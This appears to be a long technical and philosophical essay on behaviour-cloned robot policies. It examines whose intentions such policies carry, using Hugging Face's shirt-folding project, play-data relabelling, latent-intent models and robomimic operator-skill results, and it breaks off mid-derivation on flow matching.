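# Whose goals a behaviour-cloned robot policy carries

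## What behaviour cloning copies and what it means to ascribe a goal

Behaviour cloning trains robots by example. A person, called the operator, steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the movements of the arms. Each recorded attempt at the task is called an episode. A neural network then learns to predict the movements from the images. The trained network is a policy, a function that takes what the robot senses, usually together with an instruction in words, and returns the robot's next actions. Robot policies such as Google DeepMind's RT-2 and Physical Intelligence's π0 learned their movements largely in this way.

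Hugging Face's *Unfolding Robotics* (2026) documents one such project from start to finish. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets, built eight two-armed robots and had people fold T-shirts with them for several weeks. The company thanks nine operators by name. The full dataset contains 5,688 episodes, about 131 hours in total, paired with the instruction "fold the t-shirt". The team further trained π0.5, a pretrained successor to π0, on the recordings. The best resulting policy folded the shirt on its own in 18 of 20 test attempts, succeeding with all ten shirts that started flat and eight of the ten that started crumpled.

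That fold may serve several people's aims. The operators may have wanted a neat shirt, or just to finish the session. The engineers wanted a working robot, and whoever enters the instruction wants a folded shirt. Whether the policy itself wants anything is a separate question.

On one view, a cloned policy only imitates. This view combines the claim that the policy has no goals of its own with the claim that any purpose its behaviour shows comes from a mixture of its operators' intentions. The two claims are independent. A policy could lack a goal of its own while its behaviour serves an aim that no operator held, such as the aim of the engineer who threw out half of the recordings. It could also have acquired a goal that happens to match what the operators wanted. Evidence for one claim therefore gives little support to the other.

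### The cloning objective

Most of the policies at issue are vision-language-action models (VLAs). RT-2 introduced the term, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026). A VLA starts as a vision-language model, a network pretrained on large amounts of web images and text, and is then trained further to output robot actions. The pretrained part is called the backbone. RT-2 wrote its actions as text tokens so that the backbone could produce them as it produces words. π0 adds a smaller network, the action expert, which turns the backbone's internal features into continuous movements. Most recent VLAs for handling objects predict an action chunk, a short run of future actions, all at once. In the shirt project, a chunk held 30 actions, or one second of motion, and each action set 16 values, for seven joints and a gripper on each arm.

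Training by cloning comes down to one formula. *RL$^2$-VLA* (2026) states it as an expected value over the dataset, which amounts to an average over all recorded moments:

$$\text{choose } \theta \text{ to maximise}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(c_i\mid o_i,\ell_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded moments, $o_i$ the observation at moment $i$, $\ell_i$ the instruction, $c_i$ the chunk of actions that followed in the recording, and $\theta$ the adjustable weights of the network. Training adjusts the weights to raise the average logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the movements the operator performed. Suppose an operator moved the gripper to the left sleeve and the policy gave that movement a probability of 0.2. The logarithm for this moment is log 0.2, about −1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the logarithm rises to about −0.22.

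No term in the formula measures whether the shirt ended up folded. If an operator drops the sleeve and picks it up again, the drop and the recovery count equally as movements to reproduce. Reinforcement learning, the main alternative, instead maximises the expected sum of rewards over time, $\sum_t \gamma^{t-1} r^t$, where $r^t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, so somebody must first write down what earns a reward. This difference matters because, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a robot completes a task through its physical effects and not by producing a plausible sequence of actions. For example, in its first attempts, Hugging Face trained π0 and π0.5 on all episodes with the plain objective, and the policies folded the shirt in 8 and 4 of 20 attempts, respectively. Neither folded a single crumpled shirt, although nearly all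 of their new training targets came from somebody trying to fold one.

Engineers who want success to influence cloning have to add a signal for it. In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to estimate from video how far a folding attempt has progressed, then gave more weight in the cloning loss to recorded movements that advanced the fold. Their weighted policy succeeded in 83% of attempts from a flat shirt and 67% from a crumpled one, compared with 8% and 0% for plain cloning. Hugging Face's best policy used the same weighting, so it copies its operators with a correction that the engineers chose. Choosing which episodes to keep can have a similar effect, as the case of π0 will show.

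The formula is also slightly idealised. π0 and its successors use flow matching, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a chunk of movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *$\pi_{0.7}$*, note that an action expert trained this way optimises an approximate lower bound on the log-probability, not the log-probability itself. This changes little about what cloning copies, because the training target is still the recorded action.

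### Several demonstrators, one clone

The second claim has a reasonable mathematical basis. Suppose several demonstrators, numbered $k = 1, 2, \dots$, contribute to a dataset. We can describe each demonstrator's habits by $\pi_k(a\mid s)$, the probability that demonstrator $k$ performs action $a$ in situation $s$. The situation is everything the policy receives as input, which includes the instruction but not the demonstrator's identity.

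Now take all recorded moments with the same situation $s$. Some come from one demonstrator and some from another, so the frequency of action $a$ among them is, by the ordinary rule for summing over cases,

$$p(a\mid s)=\sum_k p(k\mid s)\,\pi_k(a\mid s)$$

It remains to find the policy that scores best on the cloning objective. For a given situation the score is the expected value of $\log \pi(a\mid s)$ when $a$ follows the frequencies $p(a\mid s)$. This equals $-H(p)-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)$. The first term, the entropy of the recorded actions, does not depend on the policy at all. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities lie from the recorded frequencies. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. The ideal clone therefore reproduces the frequencies exactly:

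$$\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_k p(k\mid s)\,\pi_k(a\mid s)$$

*Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles* (Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel, 2020) gives the formula in this form. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) derives the special case in which all demonstrators count equally.

The weight $p(k\mid s)$ is demonstrator $k$'s share of all recorded moments that look like $s$. It depends on how much the demonstrator recorded and how often their way of working leads to that situation. For example, suppose that whenever a sleeve is in reach, operator A grips it with probability 0.9 and operator B with probability 0.2. For a shirt lying flat, 300 of the 400 recorded moments come from A, so the clone grips the sleeve with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725. For a shirt bunched up at the edge of the table, 90 of the 100 recorded moments come from B, so the probability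 is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. The clone behaves differently in the two situations only because the operators' shares of the data differ, and nobody chose those shares.

The derivation assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit any set of probabilities, whereas a real policy has to generalise to situations that no operator recorded. It also assumes a loss based on probabilities. Training for continuous movements often minimises squared error instead, which makes the average movement the best single prediction. If half the recordings grip a shirt by the collar and half by the hem, the average is a point in the middle of the shirt that no operator would choose. Roboticists call such demonstrations multimodal, meaning that several distinct courses of action follow the same situation in the data. Flow matching exists partly to avoid this averaging, since it can represent the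 two grips as separate options.

The weights also apply anew each time the policy predicts. Kadam and Parsa describe most VLAs as working only from the current inputs. Such a clone may begin a fold in A's style and continue it in B's. Hugging Face's first policies made indecisive motions, which fits this pattern, and the team suspected that the operators' different grips and strategies were the cause. If the policy also receives the history $\tau$ of the attempt, the weight becomes $p(k\mid \tau)$. The clone can then infer whose style it has been following and stay with it.

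### A mixture of actions is not yet a mixture of intentions

The formula contains only actions and their probabilities. To infer the second claim from it, we must assume that a mixture of people's actions carries a mixture of their intentions, which does not follow.

Actions and intentions do not correspond one to one. An operator who lifts a sleeve to fold it makes the same movement at that moment as one who lifts it to smooth the shirt first, and the formula has the same entry for both. Two operators who both want a neatly folded shirt may also grip it in different places, and a policy cloned from them mixes their movements even though they share one intention.

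Zhan and colleagues showed that a clone can perform much worse than its demonstrators even when they all pursue the same goal. They used a 10 by 10 maze with the goal in the top left corner and a penalty of one point for every step. They trained two simulated experts together, rewarding them for reaching the goal and also for making any clone of the pair perform badly. The experts scored −16.24 on average and the clone scored −44.27, so the clone took nearly three times as long to reach the goal. The experts' plans included detours and pauses, which delay an expert only slightly if it sticks to one plan. The clone in effect picks one of the two experts at random at every step, so it keeps switching between their plans and makes slower progress.

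These experts were artificially trained to make imitation fail, which people folding shirts don't try to do. Zhan and colleagues also cloned pairs of experts with a similar score but without the hostile training, and that clone did no worse than the experts (−16.67 against −16.74). In preliminary tests, a clone that could use the history of the attempt also mostly matched the hostile experts. The result therefore doesn't predict what will happen with ordinary robot data. It does refute the inference, because a clone of the hostile experts copied everyone's actions in the right proportions and still served their common goal badly.

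A clone can also outperform its demonstrators. Zhang and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move in human chess games, leaving out all games by players above a certain rating. A network trained only on players rated up to 1000 played at around 1500, but only at low temperature, a setting that makes it almost always pick the move to which it assigns the highest probability instead of sampling from the whole distribution. Picking the most probable move amounts to a majority vote among the demonstrators, which removes many blunders because weak players blunder in different places. In Zhang and colleagues' theoretical model, a clone cannot beat its best demonstrator without this step, because a clone that weights its demonstrators equally earns exactly the average of their rewards when judged on single decisions. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 showed no such improvement,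 which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less variety in its data.

Both cases count against the second claim as it is usually stated. The clone may achieve the demonstrators' shared goal much less well than any of them, or much better, depending on how their actions combine and how the engineers sample from the policy. To say whose intentions a policy carries, we need to know the proportions of the mixture, what the operators intended when they made the recordings, and who else contributed to them.

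### Who could own the goal

At least six parties make decisions that shape a cloned policy, and the goals it carries could belong to any of them or to the policy itself. One person may fill several of these roles, and in a small project usually does.

| Party | What this party decides | In the shirt project |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The movements in each episode | Nine named people, whose grips and strategies differed |
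| Task-setter | Which tasks operators perform, and how | The team, which defined a flat and a crumpled starting position and held sessions to agree on one way of folding |
| Annotator | The instruction, grade or mistake label on an episode | The team, with one instruction; a trained network supplied the progress scores |
| Curator | Which episodes stay in the data, and how heavily each one counts | The team, which assembled a smaller set of 1,200 episodes |
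| Authors of the pretraining data | The texts, images and earlier robot recordings behind the ready-made model | The people behind the web data and robot demonstrations that went into π0.5 |
| User | The instruction when the robot runs | Whoever asks for a folded shirt |
| Policy | Nothing, if the first claim is right | The trained network |

The view under test covers only the first row, but the sessions on folding technique were also meant to shape what the policy learned. There are many valid ways to fold a T-shirt, and Hugging Face judged that it had too little data to teach the policy all of them, so it asked the operators to converge on a single sequence. An operator who gave up a favourite fold for the agreed one was carrying out someone else's decision about how to fold, even if the operator had a say in the session. The curated set standardised technique further by combining the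 best of the existing episodes with new ones in which all operators used similar grips, sequences and timing.

How much each party's choices shape the finished behaviour varies from case to case. If the behaviour in a given case serves a goal, the question is which of the seven candidates set it.

### Three grounds for ascribing a goal

Asking whose goals a behaviour-cloned policy carries assumes that we can tell when behaviour serves a goal. Goal-ascription means saying that a system pursues a certain goal and giving grounds for saying so. Three grounds are in use, and they sometimes lead to different conclusions.

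The most permissive test for ascribing a goal is prediction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this approach the intentional stance: one treats a thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and sees whether this predicts what it will do. Nothing about its internal workings has to be settled first. Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance* gives the example of predicting how a plant will turn its leaves by supposing that it aims for as much light as possible and believes that holding its leaves flat towards the source will achieve this. On Dennett's account, anything that can be successfully predicted this way is an intentional system. The London Review of Books' *Dennett’s Ark* reports that he sometimes treats even a thermostat this way.

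By a stricter, causal standard, a system has the goal of a folded shirt only if it contains a representation of the folded shirt that causes its movements. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) calls research that looks for goals in a model's internal states mechanistic, and distinguishes it from behavioural research.

The remaining ground for ascribing a goal is the system's history. A system has a goal in this sense if somebody designed it to bring about an outcome, or if some process selected it because it brought that outcome about. A clock is for telling the time even if it doesn't represent time or has stopped. Dennett's design stance also considers how a thing was built, but uses that knowledge to predict what the thing will do.

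Hugging Face's policies show that the three can differ. The early version of π0.5 failed all ten attempts to fold a crumpled shirt, so anyone who predicted its behaviour from the goal "fold this shirt" would have been wrong about the outcome every time. By its history it is still a shirt-folding policy, since the same team built it for the same purpose as the later version that worked. Even on the predictive test, the failure does not settle whether the policy had the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard insist that a test of behaviour has to separate being directed at a goal from being able to reach it, and a clumsy system may fail at something it is directed towards.

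The successful policy folds the shirt in 18 of 20 attempts, so the goal of folding it predicts the policy's behaviour well, and its makers intended that goal. But the network may not contain anything that represents a folded shirt. It may have learned a long list of responses, such as moving the gripper to a certain place when the sleeve looks a certain way. Such a network would have the goal on the grounds of prediction and history, but not on the ground of internal cause. We can't distinguish it by success rate from a network that does represent a folded shirt. A better test would be to disturb the task, for example by pulling a sleeve loose in the middle of a fold. The goal is the better predictor if the robot goes back and tucks the sleeve in, and the list is better if it carries on with the next movement in the usual sequence. Even going back would not prove an internal representation,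 because operators also recover from slips, and a clone can copy the recovery.

Ascribing a goal to a policy also requires saying which goal it is. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse in a maze is after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Similarly, under normal conditions the policy's behaviour may fit "a folded shirt", "a shirt folded in the agreed sequence" and "movements like those in the recordings" equally well. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure and only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. That is a strong conclusion, and attempts to measure goal-directedness formally are discussed later. Whether or not they are right, the ambiguity is a practical difficulty because the three descriptions point to different owners of the goal. The first points to the user and the engineers, the second to the task-setter,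 and the third to the operators.

A clone's history is also an ambiguous ground for ascribing a goal to it, because the goal depends on which selection one counts. The training algorithm kept changes to the network that made the recorded movements more probable, so it selected the policy for resemblance to its operators. The team also selected for folding, by discarding episodes whose final image did not show a properly folded shirt.

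## Play data and teleoperation labels: whose intention the record holds

The claim that a cloned policy carries its operators' intentions is ambiguous, because an operator has several intentions at once. Someone folding a shirt for a dataset has accepted the task the team assigned. They have also chosen a method, such as starting with the left sleeve, and at each moment they have a smaller aim, such as closing the gripper on the hem. They may try to make the fold easy to copy, because they know a network will learn from the recording. If they are paid by the session, they may also want to finish the remaining shirts and go home.

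These aims can conflict. Someone in a hurry may carry out the assigned task but grip the cloth roughly, and someone who wants to teach may slow down at a step that needs no care. The recording does not include the aim behind the movements.

The only recorded aim is usually the assigned task. Lynch and Sermanet's *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (2020) used one dataset with 100 demonstrations of each of 18 set tasks, such as opening a drawer or pressing a red button. For *I See What You Want* (2026), Jia, Qu and colleagues collected 130 demonstrations of putting several fruits on a plate and 100 of each of four other tasks. In both cases researchers fixed the task before recording began. Jia and colleagues note that large public collections mainly attach one instruction to a whole episode. Such labels omit the operator's method and motives, though operators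 can differ a good deal in how they do the same task.

### Doing a task and showing it

The wish to teach can change a demonstration even when the task stays the same. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, modelled a demonstrator who thinks about what an observer will conclude. The observer assumes that the demonstrator is simply doing the task, and uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal $g$ from the path $m$. The demonstrator then prefers paths that lead the observer to the right goal:

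$$P_{\text{show}}(m\mid g)=\frac{P_{\text{obs}}(g\mid m)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{m'}P_{\text{obs}}(g\mid m')^{\alpha}}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the demonstrator favours the most informative path.

Suppose a block can go into a left or a right bin. People who just want it in the left bin start by moving forward half the time and left half the time, while people who want it in the right bin start forward or right equally often. A forward start is equally likely for either bin, so an observer's probability for the left bin stays at 0.5. A left start raises it to 1. A demonstrator who wants to show the observer that the goal is the left bin starts left with probability $1/(1 + 0.5^\alpha)$, which is about 0.67 for $\alpha=1$ and 0.94 for $\alpha=4$. A clone of these demonstrators would learn to start left more often than a clone of people who just want the block in the left bin, even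 though both groups had the same task.

Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people online to test the model and excluded one. Participants moved through a grid with three possible goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching the right goal (the "doing" group), and half earned one based on how well a partner did after watching them (the "showing" group). For two of the goals, the researchers counted how many times in three trials each participant entered from the side that revealed the goal. The average was 1.82 in the showing group and 1.05 in the doing group.

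In another experiment, with 58 people, some coloured tiles were safe and others took away points. People who were showing took detours over the safe colours and sometimes walked in loops. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people who were doing. The two groups won about the same number of points, so you could not have told them apart by score.

Ho and colleagues also fed the paths to an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which infers the rewards behind a demonstration. It recovered the true rewards better from people who were showing the task to others. Behaviour cloning does not infer rewards. It would learn the loops as movements to reproduce, so the robot would walk in loops even when nobody was there to learn from them. In a later paper, Ho, Cushman and colleagues describe a demonstrator as intending both to perform an ordinary act and to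 convey something about it. A clone can copy a gesture made for the second purpose without serving that purpose.

The participants moved around a small grid and taught other people, so the size of the effect may not carry over to robot arms. But robot operators do adapt to their learner, as Hugging Face's operators did when they agreed on one way of folding.

### Play data: the goal comes after the movement

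Roboticists use the term play data for recordings of operators handling whatever is in front of them without a set task. In *Learning Latent Plans from Play*, Lynch, Khansari and colleagues (2019) proposed training robots on such recordings and reported that they covered about four times as much of the space of possible interactions as task demonstrations collected in the same time. The operators had steered a simulated arm at a desk with a sliding door, a drawer, a block and three buttons. Lynch and Sermanet reused about seven hours of these recordings and added language to turn the play into instruction-following.

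1. A program cuts the recording into overlapping windows of one to two seconds. Windows of many lengths can start at almost every recorded moment, so seven hours yield about 10 million windows.
2. The program declares the last image of each window to be its goal, and treats the actions before it as the right way to get there.
3. Annotators watch 10,000 randomly chosen windows, or 0.1% of the total, and answer the question "How do I go from start to finish?" in one sentence.
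4. A single policy learns from both sets by behaviour cloning, with the goal as an extra input. The goal is either the last image or the annotator's sentence. Two further networks translate images and sentences into the same internal format, so that the unlabelled windows also help the policy to follow instructions.
5. When the policy runs, a user types an instruction.

Lynch and Sermanet tested the resulting policy on the 18 set tasks and on 925 chains of four tasks. They compared it with plain cloning from the set-task demonstrations, which annotators had also labelled with sentences afterwards.

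| Training data | How the goal is given | Success, single tasks | Success, chains of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-task demonstrations, about 1.5 hours | Sentence | 20.0% | 7.1% |
| Play data cut to about 1.5 hours | Sentence | 47.1% | 25.0% |
| All play data, no sentences | Image | 66.4% | 53.0% |
| All play data, with 10,000 labelled windows | Sentence | 68.6% | 52.1% |
| The same, with a language model pretrained on general text | Sentence | 74.1% | 61.8% |

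The lowest-ranked policy learned from the only operators who were trying to do the test tasks. If a clone followed instructions by adopting its operators' goals, the set-task recordings should have given it an advantage. The result doesn't show that operators' intentions are useless, because play data also gives a policy more varied situations to learn from.

Relabelling works whether or not anyone intended the outcome. If an operator reaches for a button and the robot's forearm accidentally pushes a sliding door a little to the right, the window of data ending at that moment is still a correct example of how to get the door into its new position. If an annotator then labels the window "push the door to the right", the dataset includes the accident as a demonstration of that task.

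Several labels describe things hardly anyone would set out to do, such as "do nothing" and "slightly close your hand". Another, "slightly pull the drawer and then reach for its handle", probably joins the end of one act to the start of the next. The program set the cuts, so a window need not begin or end where an intention did. The researchers also influenced the wording by asking annotators to describe only the main actions, as if instructing another person. They expected "open the drawer" to be more useful than an account of what the fingers do.

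What the policy can do still depends on what the operators did. The drawer opens in the recordings because people opened it, presumably on purpose in most cases, and a policy trained on random movements could do little that is useful. When a window contains the whole of such an act, the annotator's sentence probably matches what the operator wanted at that moment, but the procedure doesn't check whether it does.

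When a user types "open the drawer" and the drawer opens, the operators supplied the movements, the annotators linked the words to the outcome, and the researchers decided that outcomes would count as goals. The user wants the drawer open now, but the operator may have opened it weeks earlier out of curiosity. At most, the policy carries the small aim behind the operator's movement, and only for some windows of the play data.

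People who wrote the pretraining text can also contribute to the goals a policy carries. With the pretrained language model, the policy succeeded on 60.2% of about 15,000 reworded instructions absent from its training, compared with 37.6% without it. On about 240,000 instructions in 16 languages, it succeeded on 56.0%. The pretrained model let people request the same movements in words that no annotator had written.

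### Reading intent from teleoperation video

An operator's aim might still be recoverable from the recording itself. Jia and colleagues trained a vision-language model to describe what an operator is trying to do, without showing it the instruction. They assembled 6,600 episodes from eleven sources and labelled 13,653 actions and 9,702 missions in them. An action is the step under way, such as "pick up the apple", and a mission is the immediate goal that the step serves, such as "put the apple on the plate". Both kinds of label are necessary because the same grasp could end with the apple in a basket or in somebody's hand.

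The model receives four frames per camera and a text list of the steps already completed. To compare the meaning of its description with that of the label, a separate network turns both into vectors. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. On 550 test episodes, the trained model scored 0.825 for actions and 0.821 for missions. The best scores among six untrained baselines were 0.581 and 0.564, and GPT-4o scored 0.563 and 0.470. For the 35.4% of test actions whose labels at both levels were new to the model, its scores fell to 0.726 and 0.717, still well above the baselines.

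This is good evidence that the assigned task leaves readable traces in a recording, but weaker evidence that the model infers intention from the operator's movements. At the start of an action, given only a still image of the scene and the list of earlier steps, the model already scores 0.776 at both levels. With 95% of the action as input, the scores rise only to 0.855 and 0.849. Much of its success therefore seems to come from learned patterns in what people usually do in such a scene. For example, an apple next to an empty basket suggests a mission before anyone has moved.

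The labels have a similar origin. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, proposed a list of actions from each episode's instruction and opening images, then grouped actions into missions where one clearly continued into the next. Another model found the start and end of each action in the video, and people checked and corrected the results in about half of the episodes. The operators took no part, so a high score means agreement with annotators whose information came mostly from the assigned task. In 224 episodes, taken from a collection of language-annotated play, the instruction may itself be a description someone added later.

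A demonstration of putting the apple on the plate would get the same two labels whether the operator meant it as a careful lesson or was rushing to finish. The labels also record little about method beyond the order of the steps.

Jia and colleagues did consult operators in a further experiment on a real robot. The operator began a task by remote control, and the model guessed the mission. If the guess was right, the operator approved it and a π0.5 policy took over, with the guess as its instruction. In five tasks with five trials each, people spent 34.6% less time steering than when GPT-4o made the guesses. Operator approval is a better check on intention than the labels are, although the reported measure is the time saved, not how often operators agreed. The policy had learned its movements from earlier demonstrations, but here it served the goal of the person at the controls, who had become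 its user.

### "Intent" as a variable inside a model

Many robotics papers use "intent" for something that neither an operator nor an annotator has described. They add a latent (unobserved) variable to the policy, and training determines what its values represent. They do this because multimodal demonstrations show several ways to get from the same start to the same end, so the start and end alone don't determine which one the policy should imitate. *Learning Latent Plans from Play* and its successors handle this with a latent plan, a short list of numbers that, according to *PLATO* (2022), captures both which goal to reach and how to reach it. During training, one network computes the plan from the whole recorded window, another learns to predict it from the start and the goal, and the policy uses the plan to reproduce the actions. When the robot runs, only the prediction is available.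 *DreamFormer* (2026) still uses this method as its starting point for work with play data.

In the original experiments, the plans clustered by task without any task labels. The same actions can fit many different sets of intentions, so this clustering doesn't show that the network had found the operators' intentions. Suppose half of the recordings grip a shirt by the collar and half by the hem. A model with two equally common intents fits this split if one intent always leads to the collar and the other always to the hem. It fits equally well if they lead to the collar with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, since 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, or if both have probability 0.5. Following a whole attempt rules out some of these explanations, but the one that remains may not be what an operator had in mind.

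*Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets* (Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues, 2017) shows that the intentions a policy learns can differ from those of the demonstrators. Its policy receives a "latent intention" as an extra input, and training rewards it for behaving so that another network can tell which intention it received. This worked well on a simulated walker, where the input's three values came to stand for running forwards, jumping and running backwards. In another experiment, the demonstrations showed an arm reaching a single target in one consistent way, but the policy was allowed two intentions. It learned two different routes to the target. The demonstrations contained no second intention, so the split came from the training reward. With four targets and a continuous latent variable, the policy found only two of the targets.

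In *IDIL*, Seo and Unhelkar (2024) define intent as a person's preferred approach to a task, which may change along the way. They acknowledge that models with different intents can produce the same observable behaviour. To tie the learned intents to real ones, they supplied intent labels for 20% of the training demonstrations. On recordings of people moving boxes to a truck, their model identified the intent correctly in 60% of time steps, compared with about 20% for random guessing. The method needs a complete list of possible intents in advance, so if a researcher lists only which box the person is heading for, it cannot detect a wish to teach or to finish early.

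Recent work on VLAs also uses "intent" to describe the shape of a motion. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Mimic Intent, Not Just Trajectories*, split each chunk of movement into slow and fast components, as one can split a sound into low and high notes. They call the code for the slow components the intent token. Its values form clusters such as "Pick up" and "Move forward", and copying the token from one demonstration can help a robot perform a new task. But two operators who lift a sleeve in the same way for different purposes would produce the same token.

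*Act with Intent* (Lee, Mo and Han, 2026) uses "intent" in a sense closer to its everyday meaning, for the local objective that a stretch of behaviour should achieve under the instruction. Since demonstrations don't label this objective, a pretrained vision-language model infers it from each recorded segment, and the policy learns to reproduce that interpretation internally before it chooses its actions. On a simulated benchmark of four tasks, this raised the success rate of GR00T-N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA, from 64.3% to 84.7%. The goal passed to the policy is therefore the vision-language model's reading of what the operator was doing, and it can shape what the robot does even if the operator would have described the movement differently.

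## Six operators and one task: differences of strategy and skill

Most large robot datasets combine the work of many operators, so a clone is trained on several people's habits at once. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) collected a set of recordings known as robomimic for *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, a study of how robots learn from human demonstrations of uneven quality. The recordings allow a direct comparison between one operator and six. The study has five simulated tasks and three real ones. In Lift, the easiest, an arm picks up a cube. In Can, it moves a drink can from one bin to another, and in Square, it fits a square nut over a rod. In Transport, two arms fetch a hammer and hand it over, and in Tool Hang, an arm assembles a frame and hangs a wrench on it.

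The operators steered the simulated arms with their smartphones while watching a video stream in a browser. For Square, one experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations, and a group of six recorded 50 each. Mandlekar and colleagues grade two of the six as "better" (experienced), two as "okay" (adequate) and two as "worse" (inexperienced). All six were assigned the same task, so they could differ only in how they did it and in what else they wanted.

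### Cloning with and without memory

Mandlekar and colleagues cloned these recordings in several ways, including memoryless and history-dependent cloning. Memoryless cloning predicts the next action from the current situation alone. History-dependent cloning uses a recurrent network, which carries a summary of earlier moments forward from step to step. The robot acts 20 times a second and the network clears its memory every ten steps, so the summary covers half a second at most. That is long enough to show that the arm has stopped moving, but not to show how it approached the nut several seconds ago.

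The scoring method biases the reported success rates upward. Mandlekar and colleagues tested each policy 40 times during a training run, with 50 attempts per test, and kept the best success rate. They averaged these best rates over three runs with different random seeds. If all 40 versions of a policy truly succeeded 60% of the time, luck alone would raise the best rate to about 75%. Comparisons between the methods are more reliable than the absolute figures because every method was scored the same way.

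The results for Square, with the exact position of the nut as input, were as follows.

| Operators in the training data | Demonstrations | Memoryless | History-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One experienced operator | 200 | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| All six | 300 | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| Two "worse" | 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Two "okay" | 100 | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Two "better" | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| "Worse" and "okay" | 200 | 28.7% | 55.3% |
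| "Worse" and "better" | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| "Okay" and "better" | 200 | 56.7% | 74.0% |

Policies trained on demonstrations from six operators did worse than policies trained on one operator's, even though the six recorded 100 more demonstrations. The success rate was 6 percentage points lower for the policy with memory and 26 points lower for the policy without it. When the policy with memory used camera images instead of exact positions, the gap was similar (82.0% with one operator and 76.7% with six).

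### Whose behaviour the clone absorbed

Adding the worst operators' recordings to the best operators' raised the history-dependent policy's success rate from 66.0% to 73.3% and lowered the memoryless policy's from 58.7% to 46.7%. Both policies were trained on the same recordings, so what a cloned policy learns from an operator depends partly on the network the engineers chose.

The history-dependent clone did better than a clone of either pair, whereas a blend of its operators' skill would have put it between 39.3% and 66.0%. The worst operators therefore contributed something useful without passing on their level of success. This was most likely variety, since the nut starts in a random place each time and 100 more demonstrations cover 100 more places. Adding the "okay" operators instead gave almost the same result, 74.0%, which fits this explanation. A cleaner test would have added another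 100 demonstrations from the best pair, and the 84.0% from 200 demonstrations by one experienced operator suggests that those would have helped more. The gain of 7 points is also uncertain, because scores varied by about 6 points across the three runs on the mixed data.

The worst operators did not have an equal share in the mixture, either. They took 357 steps on average to place the nut, and the best operators took 185. Cloning averages over recorded moments, so with equal numbers of demonstrations the worst pair supplied 357/(357 + 185), or 66%, of the training data. In the full set of six, the worst pair supplied 44% and the best pair 23%. Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, describe the effect by splitting the data into behaviours $\pi_i$, each used in its own set of situations $\mathcal D_i$, and writing the cloning loss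 as

$$\mathcal L=\sum_i \rho_i\;\mathbb E_{\mathcal D_i}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big]$$

where $\rho_i$ is the share of recorded moments that belong to behaviour $i$. A network that can't fit everything will fit the behaviour with the largest share best, and Parekh and colleagues name teachers of differing skill as one source of such imbalance. Nobody at robomimic decided that slow operators should count for more. It followed from counting moments equally, unless a curator corrects for it by choosing which operators to keep, as the case of π0 will show.

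Success rates measure only how useful each operator's recordings were. Mandlekar and colleagues did not measure whose grips or routes the policies reproduced. A policy that places the nut in 73.3% of attempts could move like the best operators throughout, or like the worst ones with fewer mistakes.

### Why an average can be nobody's action

Differences of method can do more damage than differences of speed. Suppose an obstacle stands between the gripper and the nut. Half the operators pass it 20 cm to the left and half pass it 20 cm to the right. If a policy trained on squared error predicts the sideways position $x$, measured from the middle of the obstacle, its expected error is

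$$L(x)=0.5\,(x+20)^2+0.5\,(x-20)^2=x^2+400$$

The error is smallest at $x=0$, so the policy steers straight into the obstacle, even though every operator meant to avoid it and did. For the same reason, it would grip a shirt midway between collar and hem. Taking the left-hand route every time would avoid the collision but double the error to 800. An unequal split between the routes doesn't necessarily prevent the collision. If 70% of operators go left, the best prediction is 0.7 × (−20) + 0.3 × 20 = −8 cm, which still hits an obstacle 20 cm wide.

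A mixture output solves this by letting the network predict several candidate actions with a probability for each. Robomimic's policies used five bell curves:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_{j=1}^{5} w_j(s)\;\mathcal N\big(a;\,\mu_j(s),\,\sigma_j^2(s)\big)$$

For situation $s$, the network outputs the centre $\mu_j$, the width $\sigma_j$ and the weight $w_j$ of each curve. It can centre one curve at −20 cm and another at +20 cm, each with width 2 cm and weight 0.5. The policy then samples one of the two routes, and the probability of a position near zero is negligible.

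Flow matching reaches the same result without fixing the number of candidates. Training mixes random noise $z$ with a recorded action $a$ to get $I_t = ta+(1-t)z$, where $t$ runs from 0 (only noise) to 1 (only the action). The network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the action, $a-z$, given the mixed point. When the robot runs, the policy starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps.

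The network still minimises squared error, so it still predicts averages, but it averages only over the actions that could have produced the point it is given. Put the left route at −1 and the right route at +1, equally common, with noise of standard deviation 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a point at position $x$ belongs to the right-hand route is

$$P(\text{right}\mid x,t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2tx/(1-t)^2}}$$

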